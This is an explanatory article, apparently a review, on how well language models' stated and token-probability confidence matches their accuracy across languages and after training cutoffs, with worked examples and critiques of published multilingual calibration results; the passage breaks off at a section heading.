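# Calibration of language model confidence across languages and over time

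## What calibration is and how it is measured

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it answers questions by producing one token after another. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches the rate at which those answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Researchers have measured calibration mostly in English, on questions whose answers do not change from year to year. A model that is well calibrated on those questions may be poorly calibrated in Swahili, or on questions about a law that changed last month.

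Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right across a whole test. An accuracy of 80% doesn't help someone who has asked a single question decide whether to check the answer. Automated systems face the same problem. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and of a diagnosis system, which should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar uses of confidence for language models: a system can pass a doubtful question to a stronger model, ask a person to review the answer, or decline to answer.

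### Where the confidence comes from

A confidence signal is any number between 0 and 1 that people treat as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Researchers commonly use token probability, verbalised confidence and self-consistency.

Token probability comes from the model's own arithmetic. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a question with lettered options, a researcher reads off the probability of each letter, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and takes the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, wrote the same idea for any list of candidate answers:

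confidence = P(chosen answer | question) / Σ P(candidate | question)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. It also depends on how an answer is spelled. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples the correct answer had a probability of 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 as "dedicated". Scripts raise a similar problem. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, and found that it often put its probability on Arabic letters where the scoring looked for A, B, C or D. Latin letters alone captured 48% of the probability on the Arabic questions. Adding the Arabic letters raised this to 93% and changed the model's chosen option on 35% of the questions, although the calibration error hardly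 moved.

Verbalised confidence is what the model states in its output, as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". Researchers can get it from any model by asking, so studies of closed commercial models rely on it. But it is generated text, and the wording of the request affects it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The rewording moved the confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. The study is small, with 99 questions and two models.

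To measure self-consistency, a researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and calculates the share of samples that give the same answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used ten samples per question. The weakness of this method is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight. In the same data, verbalised confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did. A result for one signal therefore may not hold for another, even with the same model and questions.

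### The measures

In the formal definition that Guo and colleagues use, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can check this exactly, because too few answers share any one value of p. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

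ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the number in the whole test. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy agree in every bin, and an ECE of 0.10 means that they differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE depends on how the answers are binned, so small differences between papers may reflect only their choice of bins. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Mariya uses fifteen of equal width, and Grimbly uses fifteen that each hold the same number of answers.

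ECE drops the sign of each difference, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, keeps the sign, and a positive value means overconfidence on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on English question sets and found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine percentage points.

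Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overconfidence gap, though. Suppose a model answers half of its questions at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.5, and gets 70% right in each half. The overconfidence gap is zero, while the ECE is 0.20. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on the hard question sets and underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect when it occurs in human judgement. A test in a language that a model handles badly is a hard test for that model, so difficulty alone could produce some overconfidence there.

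The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. The score needs no bins, and its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so exaggeration in either direction costs points. It does not measure calibration alone, however. For a group of answers that all have confidence p and of which a share a is right, the mean squared difference works out as

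(p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (p − a)² is the squared calibration error. The term a(1 − a) remains even when calibration is perfect, and it is largest when half of the answers are right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming better calibrated, by becoming more accurate, or by better separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

Papers use the name "Brier score" for two different quantities. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) gives both formulas. The one above scores only the chosen answer. The other adds up the squared errors on every answer option, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Blind guessing among four options, with 0.25 on each, scores 0.1875 under the formula above, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, and 0.75 under the sum over options, which Mariya uses. Mariya's raw score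 of 0.806 for the model Qwen2.5-7B on English medical questions is thus slightly worse than blind guessing. Under the other formula, the same score would mean that the model is nearly always certain and mostly wrong. Brier scores from different papers can be compared only after checking which formula each paper uses.

Discrimination is a separate property from calibration. It is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence value leaves the AUROC unchanged.

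Two further measures apply when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the system answers a question only if the confidence reaches that threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective error is the error rate among them. If confidence discriminates well, a higher threshold lowers selective error but also reduces coverage. In Mariya's results for Qwen on English questions, the error rate was 43.9% when the model answered everything and 9.8% when it answered only the fifth of the questions with the highest confidence.

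### An example in two languages

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions in English and 100 in Swahili. In English, it gives 80 answers at 0.9 confidence, and 72 of them are right. It gives the other 20 at 0.5 confidence, and 10 are right. In Swahili, it gives all 100 answers at 0.4 confidence, and 40 are right.

| Measure | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 40% |
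| Mean confidence | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (chosen answer only) | 0.122 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | about 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 80% | 0% |
| Selective error at a threshold of 0.8 | 10% | none answered |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both languages, since 90% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence are right, as are 50% of those given with 0.5 and 40% of those given with 0.4. The Brier scores therefore consist entirely of the a(1 − a) term, which is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122 in English and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in Swahili.

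The English AUROC compares each of the 82 right answers with each of the 18 wrong ones, which makes 1,476 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them (72 × 10), the two tie in 676, and the right answer has the lower confidence in the remaining 80. Counting ties as half gives (720 + 338) / 1,476, or about 0.72. In Swahili every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

With the threshold set at 0.8, the system answers most English questions, with one error in ten, but answers no Swahili questions. Lowering the threshold does not help in Swahili, because the system still answers nothing at any setting above 0.4, and at 0.4 it answers everything and gets 60% wrong. The Swahili confidence matches accuracy on the test as a whole but cannot show which answers are more likely to be right. Grimbly makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time and reports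 30% confidence on every question.

### Recalibration

Poor calibration is often easy to repair through recalibration, which maps a model's raw confidence to better calibrated confidence. The mapping is fitted on questions with known answers after the model has been trained, and it doesn't change the model.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for its simplicity, has a single adjustable number. The model's probabilities come from raw scores z, one for each option, and the method divides all of these scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

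confidence = largest value of exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Changing T doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Researchers usually choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable on a held-out set. For Qwen on English medical questions, Mariya's fitted temperature was 8.7, a sign of severe overconfidence, and applying it cut the ECE from 0.39 to 0.07.

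Platt scaling adjusts one score per answer using two fitted numbers, a slope (a) and a shift (b). It converts the confidence p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by a, adds b, and converts the result back into a probability. Since it needs only the final confidence, it works on verbalised confidence as well as token probability.

Platt scaling with a positive slope is a strictly increasing map, so it preserves the confidence order of every pair of answers, including ties. The AUROC therefore cannot change. The trade-off between coverage and selective error cannot change either, because any set of answers that a threshold selected before the correction can still be selected by some threshold after it. Coverage at a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, can change considerably, but the operator could get the same gain by moving the threshold instead. In the invented Swahili test, such a map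 can only move all 100 answers from 0.4 to another shared value.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case with medical exam questions, where the best temperature for a model's stated confidence was about 48. This squeezed values between 0.5 and 1.0 into a range of about 0.50–0.62 without changing the ranking of the answers or the trade-off between errors and coverage. Mariya's results for Jais look similar. After temperature scaling, Jais's ECE was 0.04 in both languages, but its AUROC was at most 0.60 because nearly all of its confidence values had moved close to the level of blind guessing.

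With three or more options, temperature scaling can occasionally change which of two questions has the higher top probability, because the result also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 on another. A temperature of 2 amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so that they sum to 1. The top values become 0.46 and 0.49, so the second question now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that such swaps are too rare to help much, and that a better ranking requires a score with new information about which answers are right.

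Recalibration also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the questions used for fitting and the questions met later come from the same distribution. This matters for other languages and for recent facts. A temperature fitted on English questions may be wrong for Swahili, and nobody can fit a correction on next year's events today, because the answers aren't available yet.

### What the English studies found

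In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and described the result as "a relatively emphatic no". When asked which process yields oxygen and sugar, T5 gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00. Many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and temperature scaling improved calibration.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It also depended on showing the model the options with letters in front of them, and replacing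 one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse. Models trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but changing the temperature corrected most of this. The paper also introduced P(True), a variant of token probability. The model proposes an answer, the researchers ask it whether that answer is true or false, and they read off the probability of "True".

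ConfidenceBench is a recent test of the confidence that models report in their output. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished English questions to fifteen commercial models of the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 generations. They chose questions that invite misplaced confidence, including some that ask for exact words from well-known books and some about facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human tester with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than blind guessing, which scores 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367.

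The paper also concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak at the top of the table, because the two leading models tie to three decimal places on a score that also rewards accuracy. The evidence that models differ from one another is much stronger. By 2026, some models' stated confidence was informative even on awkward English questions, while other models' stated confidence was less useful than none.

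### Languages with little text, and knowledge with a date

A low-resource language is one with little usable text for training and testing models. Even a language with tens of millions of speakers may have few web pages. Developers seldom publish how much of each language went into a model, so researchers estimate it. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found worse calibration outside English in most of the model families it tested. Many of the questions that researchers use to test models in low-resource languages are translated from English, and questions with known answers, which any recalibration needs, are scarce.

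A model learns from text gathered up to some date and has no later source unless it can search the web. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model actually lacks knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, defines it separately for each source. For Wikipedia, for example, it is the date of the version that best matches the model. The effective cutoff can fall well before the stated one, partly because new crawls of the web contain a lot of old text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also describes a model with knowledge from after its stated cutoff.

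Questions about recent matters fall into three cases, and what good calibration would require is different in each.

A changed fact is one whose correct answer changed after the cutoff. For example, Vietnam had 63 provinces until July 1, 2025, when a reform merged them into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test from this reform. If a model's training data end in 2024, every source in them agrees on 63, and nothing in a plain question about the number of provinces hints at a change. The training text therefore supports high confidence in a wrong answer. To be calibrated on such questions, a model would have to lower its confidence based on how often facts of that kind change and how much time may have passed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer: stale recall, where the model gives the answer that used to be correct,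 and confabulation, where it makes one up.

A model has no old answer to repeat when asked about an event after its training cutoff. Its training text may contain polls from before an election but not the result. Like a weather forecaster, the model can still be well calibrated without knowing the outcome. If it gives each of many favourites a 70% chance and about 70% of them win, it is well calibrated on those predictions. It is overconfident if it gives its best guess the confidence it would give a remembered fact.

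The remaining case is a recent event that predates the cutoff but has little coverage in the training text. People go on writing about an event for years, and a model whose data end a few weeks after it is trained on only the first reports. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the provincial merger on June 12, 2025, and the new units began work on July 1. Phan and Nguyen point out that a model whose data end between those dates may reproduce the headline without the details. It might correctly give 34 as the number of provinces but be unable to answer questions about the reform's lower level, where 3,321 communes and wards replaced 10,035. Its confidence should be lower on the second kind of question, although both kinds concern the same event from before the cutoff. The problem is probably worse in a low-resource language, where the first weeks of coverage may amount to only a few pages.

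## The case that confidence is less reliable outside English

Large language models learn mostly from English text, and most of the examples developers later use to teach them to follow instructions are also in English. Several research groups have argued that this imbalance makes models less knowledgeable in other languages and their confidence less reliable.

The argument starts with training, which penalizes the model by −log P for each token, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty has its lowest expected value when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so training pushes the model towards good calibration, but only on the text it trains on. A language that supplies one token in a thousand contributes roughly a thousandth of the total penalty, so the model can stay badly calibrated in that language while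 barely raising the total. Instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good responses, then shifts the probabilities again. If nearly all the examples are in English, this tuning doesn't correct any miscalibration it causes in other languages, such as Yoruba.

If this account is right, calibration should get worse as a language's share of the training text shrinks. Changing the language of the tuning data should also change which languages are well calibrated.

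### The first multilingual studies

*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) tested mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that classify text instead of generating it. The tasks included common-sense reasoning and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili.

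Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, studied question answering and added mT5, mBART and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They tuned all five models on SQuAD, a collection of English questions about short passages, and tested them on XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in the other eleven languages, while accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.1%. Calibration tended to be worse in languages more distant from English or with less pretraining text.

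English had an advantage in this test because the XQuAD questions come from SQuAD itself. Yang and colleagues also varied the tuning data and used TyDiQA, whose questions people wrote directly in each of nine languages. The table gives the resulting ECE.

| Tuning data | XLM-R, English | XLM-R, all nine languages | mT5, English | mT5, all nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (English) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 24.4% |
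| English part of TyDiQA | 7.3% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 27.0% |
| All of TyDiQA | 11.4% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 18.0% |

XLM-R had almost no calibration gap between languages after tuning on SQuAD, a large gap after tuning on English questions of the same kind as the test, and a small one after tuning on all nine languages. With mT5, tuning on all nine languages removed the gap. These results are good evidence that tuning affects the gap, since the same pretrained model had a large or small gap depending on the tuning data. However, the nine-language set is larger than its English part, so the amount of data may explain some of the improvement.

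Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared calibration in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They used GPT-4 to translate four English question sets, on trivia, school mathematics, common sense and science, and dropped questions whose translations differed in meaning. They measured confidence in three ways: token probability, P(True) and verbalised confidence. Averaged over the question sets and methods, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 23.0% in English, about 30% in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 41.1% in Thai. Thai is the only one of the five languages that the paper does not class as high-resource. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 22.8% in English, 22.6% in French and about 34% in the other three languages.

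The AUROC hardly varied, staying between 0.64 and 0.71 for both models in every language, so confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well in Thai as in English. The calibration error is therefore a milder problem than it appears from the ECE values, because recalibration can correct it.

### Eight models and 122 language variants

Zhou and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of eight open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (which they call LLaMA3), Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral, Aya Expanse, a DeepSeek model, Phi-4 and Olmo 3. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

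The two tests, MMMLU and Belebele, are translated benchmarks with four options per question. MMMLU has exam questions in English and 14 other languages. Belebele has questions about short passages in 122 language variants, some of which are the same language in a different script. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU and 400 from Belebele, and put eight worked examples in the same language before each question. They measured confidence by token probability, rescaled over the four options.

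On MMMLU, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, had an ECE of 20.7% in English and an average of 26.8% in the others. Qwen3 had only a small gap, and Olmo 3 was an exception to the pattern. LLaMA3's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well outside English. It was 23.8 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones in English, but only 6.3 points higher in the other languages, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

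The size of the gap depends on how confidence is measured. Zhou and colleagues repeated the MMMLU test on 200 questions in each of 14 languages, using the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter. LLaMA3's ECE was then 20.1% in English and 27.0% in the other languages. When they had the model write out its answer, the figures were 6.7% and 12.2%. English still had the lower error, but by 5 to 7 points instead of the 18 in the original test. On school mathematics problems, confidence based on the token probabilities of the whole answer gave an ECE of 18.9% in English and 42.9% in the other languages, while P(True) gave 11.0% and 12.6%.

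Belebele covers enough languages to test whether calibration varies with the amount of available text. LLaMA3 tended to have lower (better) Brier scores and higher AUROCs in languages with a larger share of the web pages in Common Crawl, with rank correlations of −0.59 and 0.66 respectively. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, and LLaMA3 is far more accurate in languages with a lot of text. The ECE does not follow the same pattern. It was lower in Lao (2.1%), Oromo (2.4%) and Ganda (2.5%) than in English (4.0%), although the model got only about a third of the questions right in those three languages.

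Aya and Qwen2.5 fit the argument much better. Their ECE on Belebele was below 5% in English, but 35% and 33% in Lingala and 33% and 30% in Hausa. Their accuracy in these two languages was close to chance, between 26% and 33%, yet their confidence was often high.

### Problems in the published numbers

The MMMLU results for LLaMA3 need a closer look, because the contrast between 23.1% and 4.6% is the study's most striking result.

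| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 | 4.6% | 0.176 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 46.1% | −5.9 | 18.2% | 0.219 | 0.72 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 | 25.8% | 0.249 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 | 28.4% | 0.273 | 0.62 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 | 23.8% | 0.215 | 0.61 |
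| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 | 8.2% | 0.194 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 23.2% | +0.1 | 41.9% | 0.196 | 0.51 |

In Yoruba, LLaMA3 comes close to guessing and spreading its probability evenly across the options. On four-option questions, a model that did exactly this would be perfectly calibrated, because it would give each answer 25% confidence and be right 25% of the time. Yoruba's ECE, the lowest after English, is therefore not evidence that the model's confidence is useful.

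The difference from English is clearer in the Brier score. Someone who knew only the model's accuracy a in a language could report a as the confidence for every answer and score a(1 − a). In English that score would be 0.237, while LLaMA3's own confidence scores 0.176, a quarter better. In Yoruba the two scores are 0.199 and 0.194. Averaged over all 14 languages other than English, they are 0.234 and 0.230, so LLaMA3's confidence adds almost nothing there to knowing its average accuracy.

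The table does not show that scarce text is the cause. Zhou and colleagues report an average ECE of 23.0% for low-resource languages and 21.7% for high-resource ones, but the high-resource average includes English and rises to 23.8% without it. ECE differs more by script, averaging 17.7% in the eight non-English languages written in the Latin alphabet and 31.2% in the six written in other scripts.

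Some of the numbers also contradict one another. The ECE cannot be larger than the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 or 0), because grouping answers into bins can only cancel differences. In Chinese, LLaMA3's mean confidence was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, so the average distance is

0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361

The ECE can therefore be at most 36.1%, but the table gives 41.9%. Aya's published average ECE, between 24% and 27% depending on the sample, is too low. ECE can't be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, and on MMMLU Aya's mean confidence was 76.9% and its accuracy was below 49%, a gap of at least 28 points.

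The ECE also cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score for the chosen answer. Mistral's Brier score of 0.062 in Hindi limits its ECE to 25%, but the published value is 39.8%. Ten of the 90 language results published for six of the models on MMMLU exceed this limit, none of them in English. The paper cites Brier's 1950 article but does not give a formula. A score averaged over the four options could explain the Hindi result, but the contradictions for Chinese and for Aya do not involve the Brier score, so no Brier formula can resolve them.

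A likely explanation is that the calculation gave every bin equal weight, regardless of how many answers it held. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right. With accuracy near zero in each of ten bins, equal weighting gives an ECE of about 50%, whatever the model's usual confidence. The published value is 49.7%. Equal weighting also means that a few answers with unusually high or low confidence can dominate the result. This would inflate the ECE most where confidence values cluster in a narrow range, as LLaMA3's do in many languages other than English.

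A second problem is how the researchers calculated the confidence values. The paper describes rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to add up to 1. The largest would then be at least 25%, but LLaMA3's mean confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so the rescaling cannot have happened in those languages. If the calculation used the model's whole vocabulary instead of the four letters, that would also explain accuracies far below guessing, such as Mistral's in Bengali or the DeepSeek model's 1.1% in Korean, because a model whose most probable token was, say, a Korean character would count as wrong whichever option it favoured. Mariya had a related problem with the Arabic model Jais, which put its probability on Arabic letters.

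The contrast between 23.1% and 4.6% is therefore unreliable. The difference in AUROC does not depend on how the bins are weighted, and it also appears in languages where the script causes no difficulty. LLaMA3 scored about 0.72 in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, against 0.80 in English. But in earlier work, Xue and colleagues used token probabilities from the same model and found an average AUROC of 0.75 in English and 0.77 in both Japanese and Thai. Most of their questions asked for a free answer instead of a letter, which may explain the conflicting results.

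### What instruction tuning does

Unlike these comparisons, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers tuned the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on instruction data from high-resource languages. They tested the models on two translated benchmarks derived from the same English exam, Global-MMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. The table gives averages across the Global-MMLU languages for OpenHermes, one of the tuning sets.

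| Model | Base: accuracy / ECE | Tuned: accuracy / ECE | Tuned with label smoothing: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% / 5.1% | 37.2% / 31.7% | 37.0% / 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% / 4.1% | 37.2% / 5.3% | 37.4% / 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% / 2.3% | 43.9% / 7.1% | 43.8% / 3.2% |

Tuning made calibration worse in all three models, drastically in Gemma, while accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points. The clearest case is Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data. Accuracy in Yoruba did not change, but confidence rose. So a model can become overconfident in a language without seeing any of it during tuning.

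The results on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, are more mixed. Tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy from 13.7% to 25.3%, more than the marginal gain the paper's abstract describes. Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0% to 13.2%. Huang and colleagues also found that tuning increased overconfidence in English. Their experiment shows how a model can become overconfident in a language it handles poorly, but it doesn't explain why models would be better calibrated in English than in other languages.

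Label smoothing, the remedy that Huang and colleagues tested, changes the target that the model trains towards. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The penalty −log P keeps falling as P approaches 1, so the model can always reduce it by making its raw scores more extreme, even on examples it already gets right. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens:

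target for the correct token = 1 − β + β/K

target for each other token = β/K

With β = 0.1 and only four possible tokens, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. The penalty is now lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, so raising the correct token's probability from 0.925 to 0.99 increases the penalty. At the minimum, the correct token's raw score exceeds each of the others by log(0.925 / 0.025), or about 3.6, whereas in ordinary training widening this gap always lowers the penalty. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so the correct token's target is about 0.9.

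This explains why smoothing restrains confidence on the tuning examples. It is less obvious why it also works in Yoruba. A plausible reason is that the model uses the same final layer to score tokens in every language. If tuning on English makes the scores more extreme in general, limiting them in English also limits them in other languages. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that tuning makes the model's internal representations less varied, which theoretical work links to poor calibration on unfamiliar data. Their experiments test neither explanation.

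Smoothing lowers confidence whether or not the model's answer is correct, so it would probably make calibration worse in a language where the model is already underconfident. Huang and colleagues also found that larger amounts of smoothing could reduce accuracy.

### Too confident or not confident enough

Zhou and colleagues often found underconfidence. LLaMA3's confidence averaged 36% across all the MMMLU languages, while its accuracy averaged 43%. Outside English, 79% of its right answers had a confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English. Aya was overconfident both in English and in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues attribute these results to Meta concentrating its alignment and safety work on English, and to Aya's developers aiming for wide language coverage and paying less attention to calibration. This explanation fits the two models, but the researchers did not train any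 models to test it.

Other evidence suggests that the same model can be overconfident in one setting and underconfident in another. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on translations of the exam that MMMLU is also based on, and found that it became more overconfident after tuning in all the languages they plotted. Zhou and colleagues found Meta's own tuned version of that model underconfident. The two groups scored the options differently, and if Zhou and colleagues did leave some probabilities unscaled, that alone would have lowered confidence. The direction of the error also depends on the task. On mathematics problems in Bengali, LLaMA3 got 14% right and had an ECE of 73% when confidence was measured from token probabilities. Underconfidence could account for at most 14 of those 73 points, so the model that looked underconfident on exam questions was severely overconfident on these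 problems.

A model's accuracy limits how underconfident it can be. When confidence is the largest of four probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, it cannot fall below 25%, so a model that is right 25% of the time cannot be underconfident on average. LLaMA3's underconfidence on MMMLU was 19 points in Japanese, 11 in Korean and German, and less than 1 in Bengali and Swahili. In Yoruba the model was slightly overconfident. On a multiple-choice test in a language it barely understands, a model can therefore be well calibrated or overconfident, but at most slightly underconfident, whatever language the developers used for tuning.

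## The case that the language gap comes from harder questions

Models answer fewer questions correctly in low-resource languages than in English. If confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly on hard questions in every language, a low AUROC in Swahili may mean only that the questions are harder for the model in Swahili. The multilingual studies so far asked a model the same questions in each language and compared its confidence without matching accuracy across languages. A gap found this way could come from less informative confidence, harder questions, or both.

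If the gap comes from harder questions, a model that learns more Swahili will also get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and developers won't need to work on confidence separately. If the gap has another cause, improving accuracy may not close it.

Confidence can fail on hard questions even when the language stays the same. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of English medical questions. The model got 72% of the questions from a US licensing exam right, with an AUROC of 0.78, and 81% of a broader set on health and biology, with an AUROC of 0.89. On specialist questions with ten options, it got 15% right and its AUROC was 0.51, about the level of chance. The researchers then tried five confidence signals on 200 of the specialist questions, and none had an AUROC above 0.52.

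However, an accurate model does not necessarily give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. She and colleagues also asked five much larger models to state their confidence. Kimi-K2.6 got 91% of 200 licensing questions right, but its AUROC was 0.46. This is a rough estimate because there were only 18 wrong answers, though the model's AUROC was 0.53 on the health and biology questions, where it got 92% right.

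### Taking accuracy out of the comparison

Researchers who compare the calibration of different models have the same problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If a is the share of its answers that are right, its ECE is |a − q|. Two models that always report 0.9 express the same confidence, but if one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the more accurate a model was relative to the other, the lower its relative ECE tended to be (correlation −0.67).

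One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another keeps every answer but changes the weights. To bring a model with accuracy a down to a lower accuracy b, it multiplies

the weight of each right answer by b / a

the weight of each wrong answer by (1 − b) / (1 − a)

If one model's accuracy is 0.8 and the other's is 0.5, each right answer from the more accurate model gets a weight of 0.625 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.5, which lowers its weighted accuracy to 0.5. With accuracy matched in these ways, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two. The same methods would work for comparing one model's calibration in two languages.

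Using a formula to adjust for accuracy can give misleading results. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) initially used the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence tracks correctness with how well it would be expected to, given performance on the task. The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, and on open-ended questions it comes out near 1 by construction. Earlier versions of the paper also reported that more accurate models used their knowledge less efficiently, but this result disappeared once Cacioli corrected a bias in the scoring of long answers.

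### English against sixteen African languages

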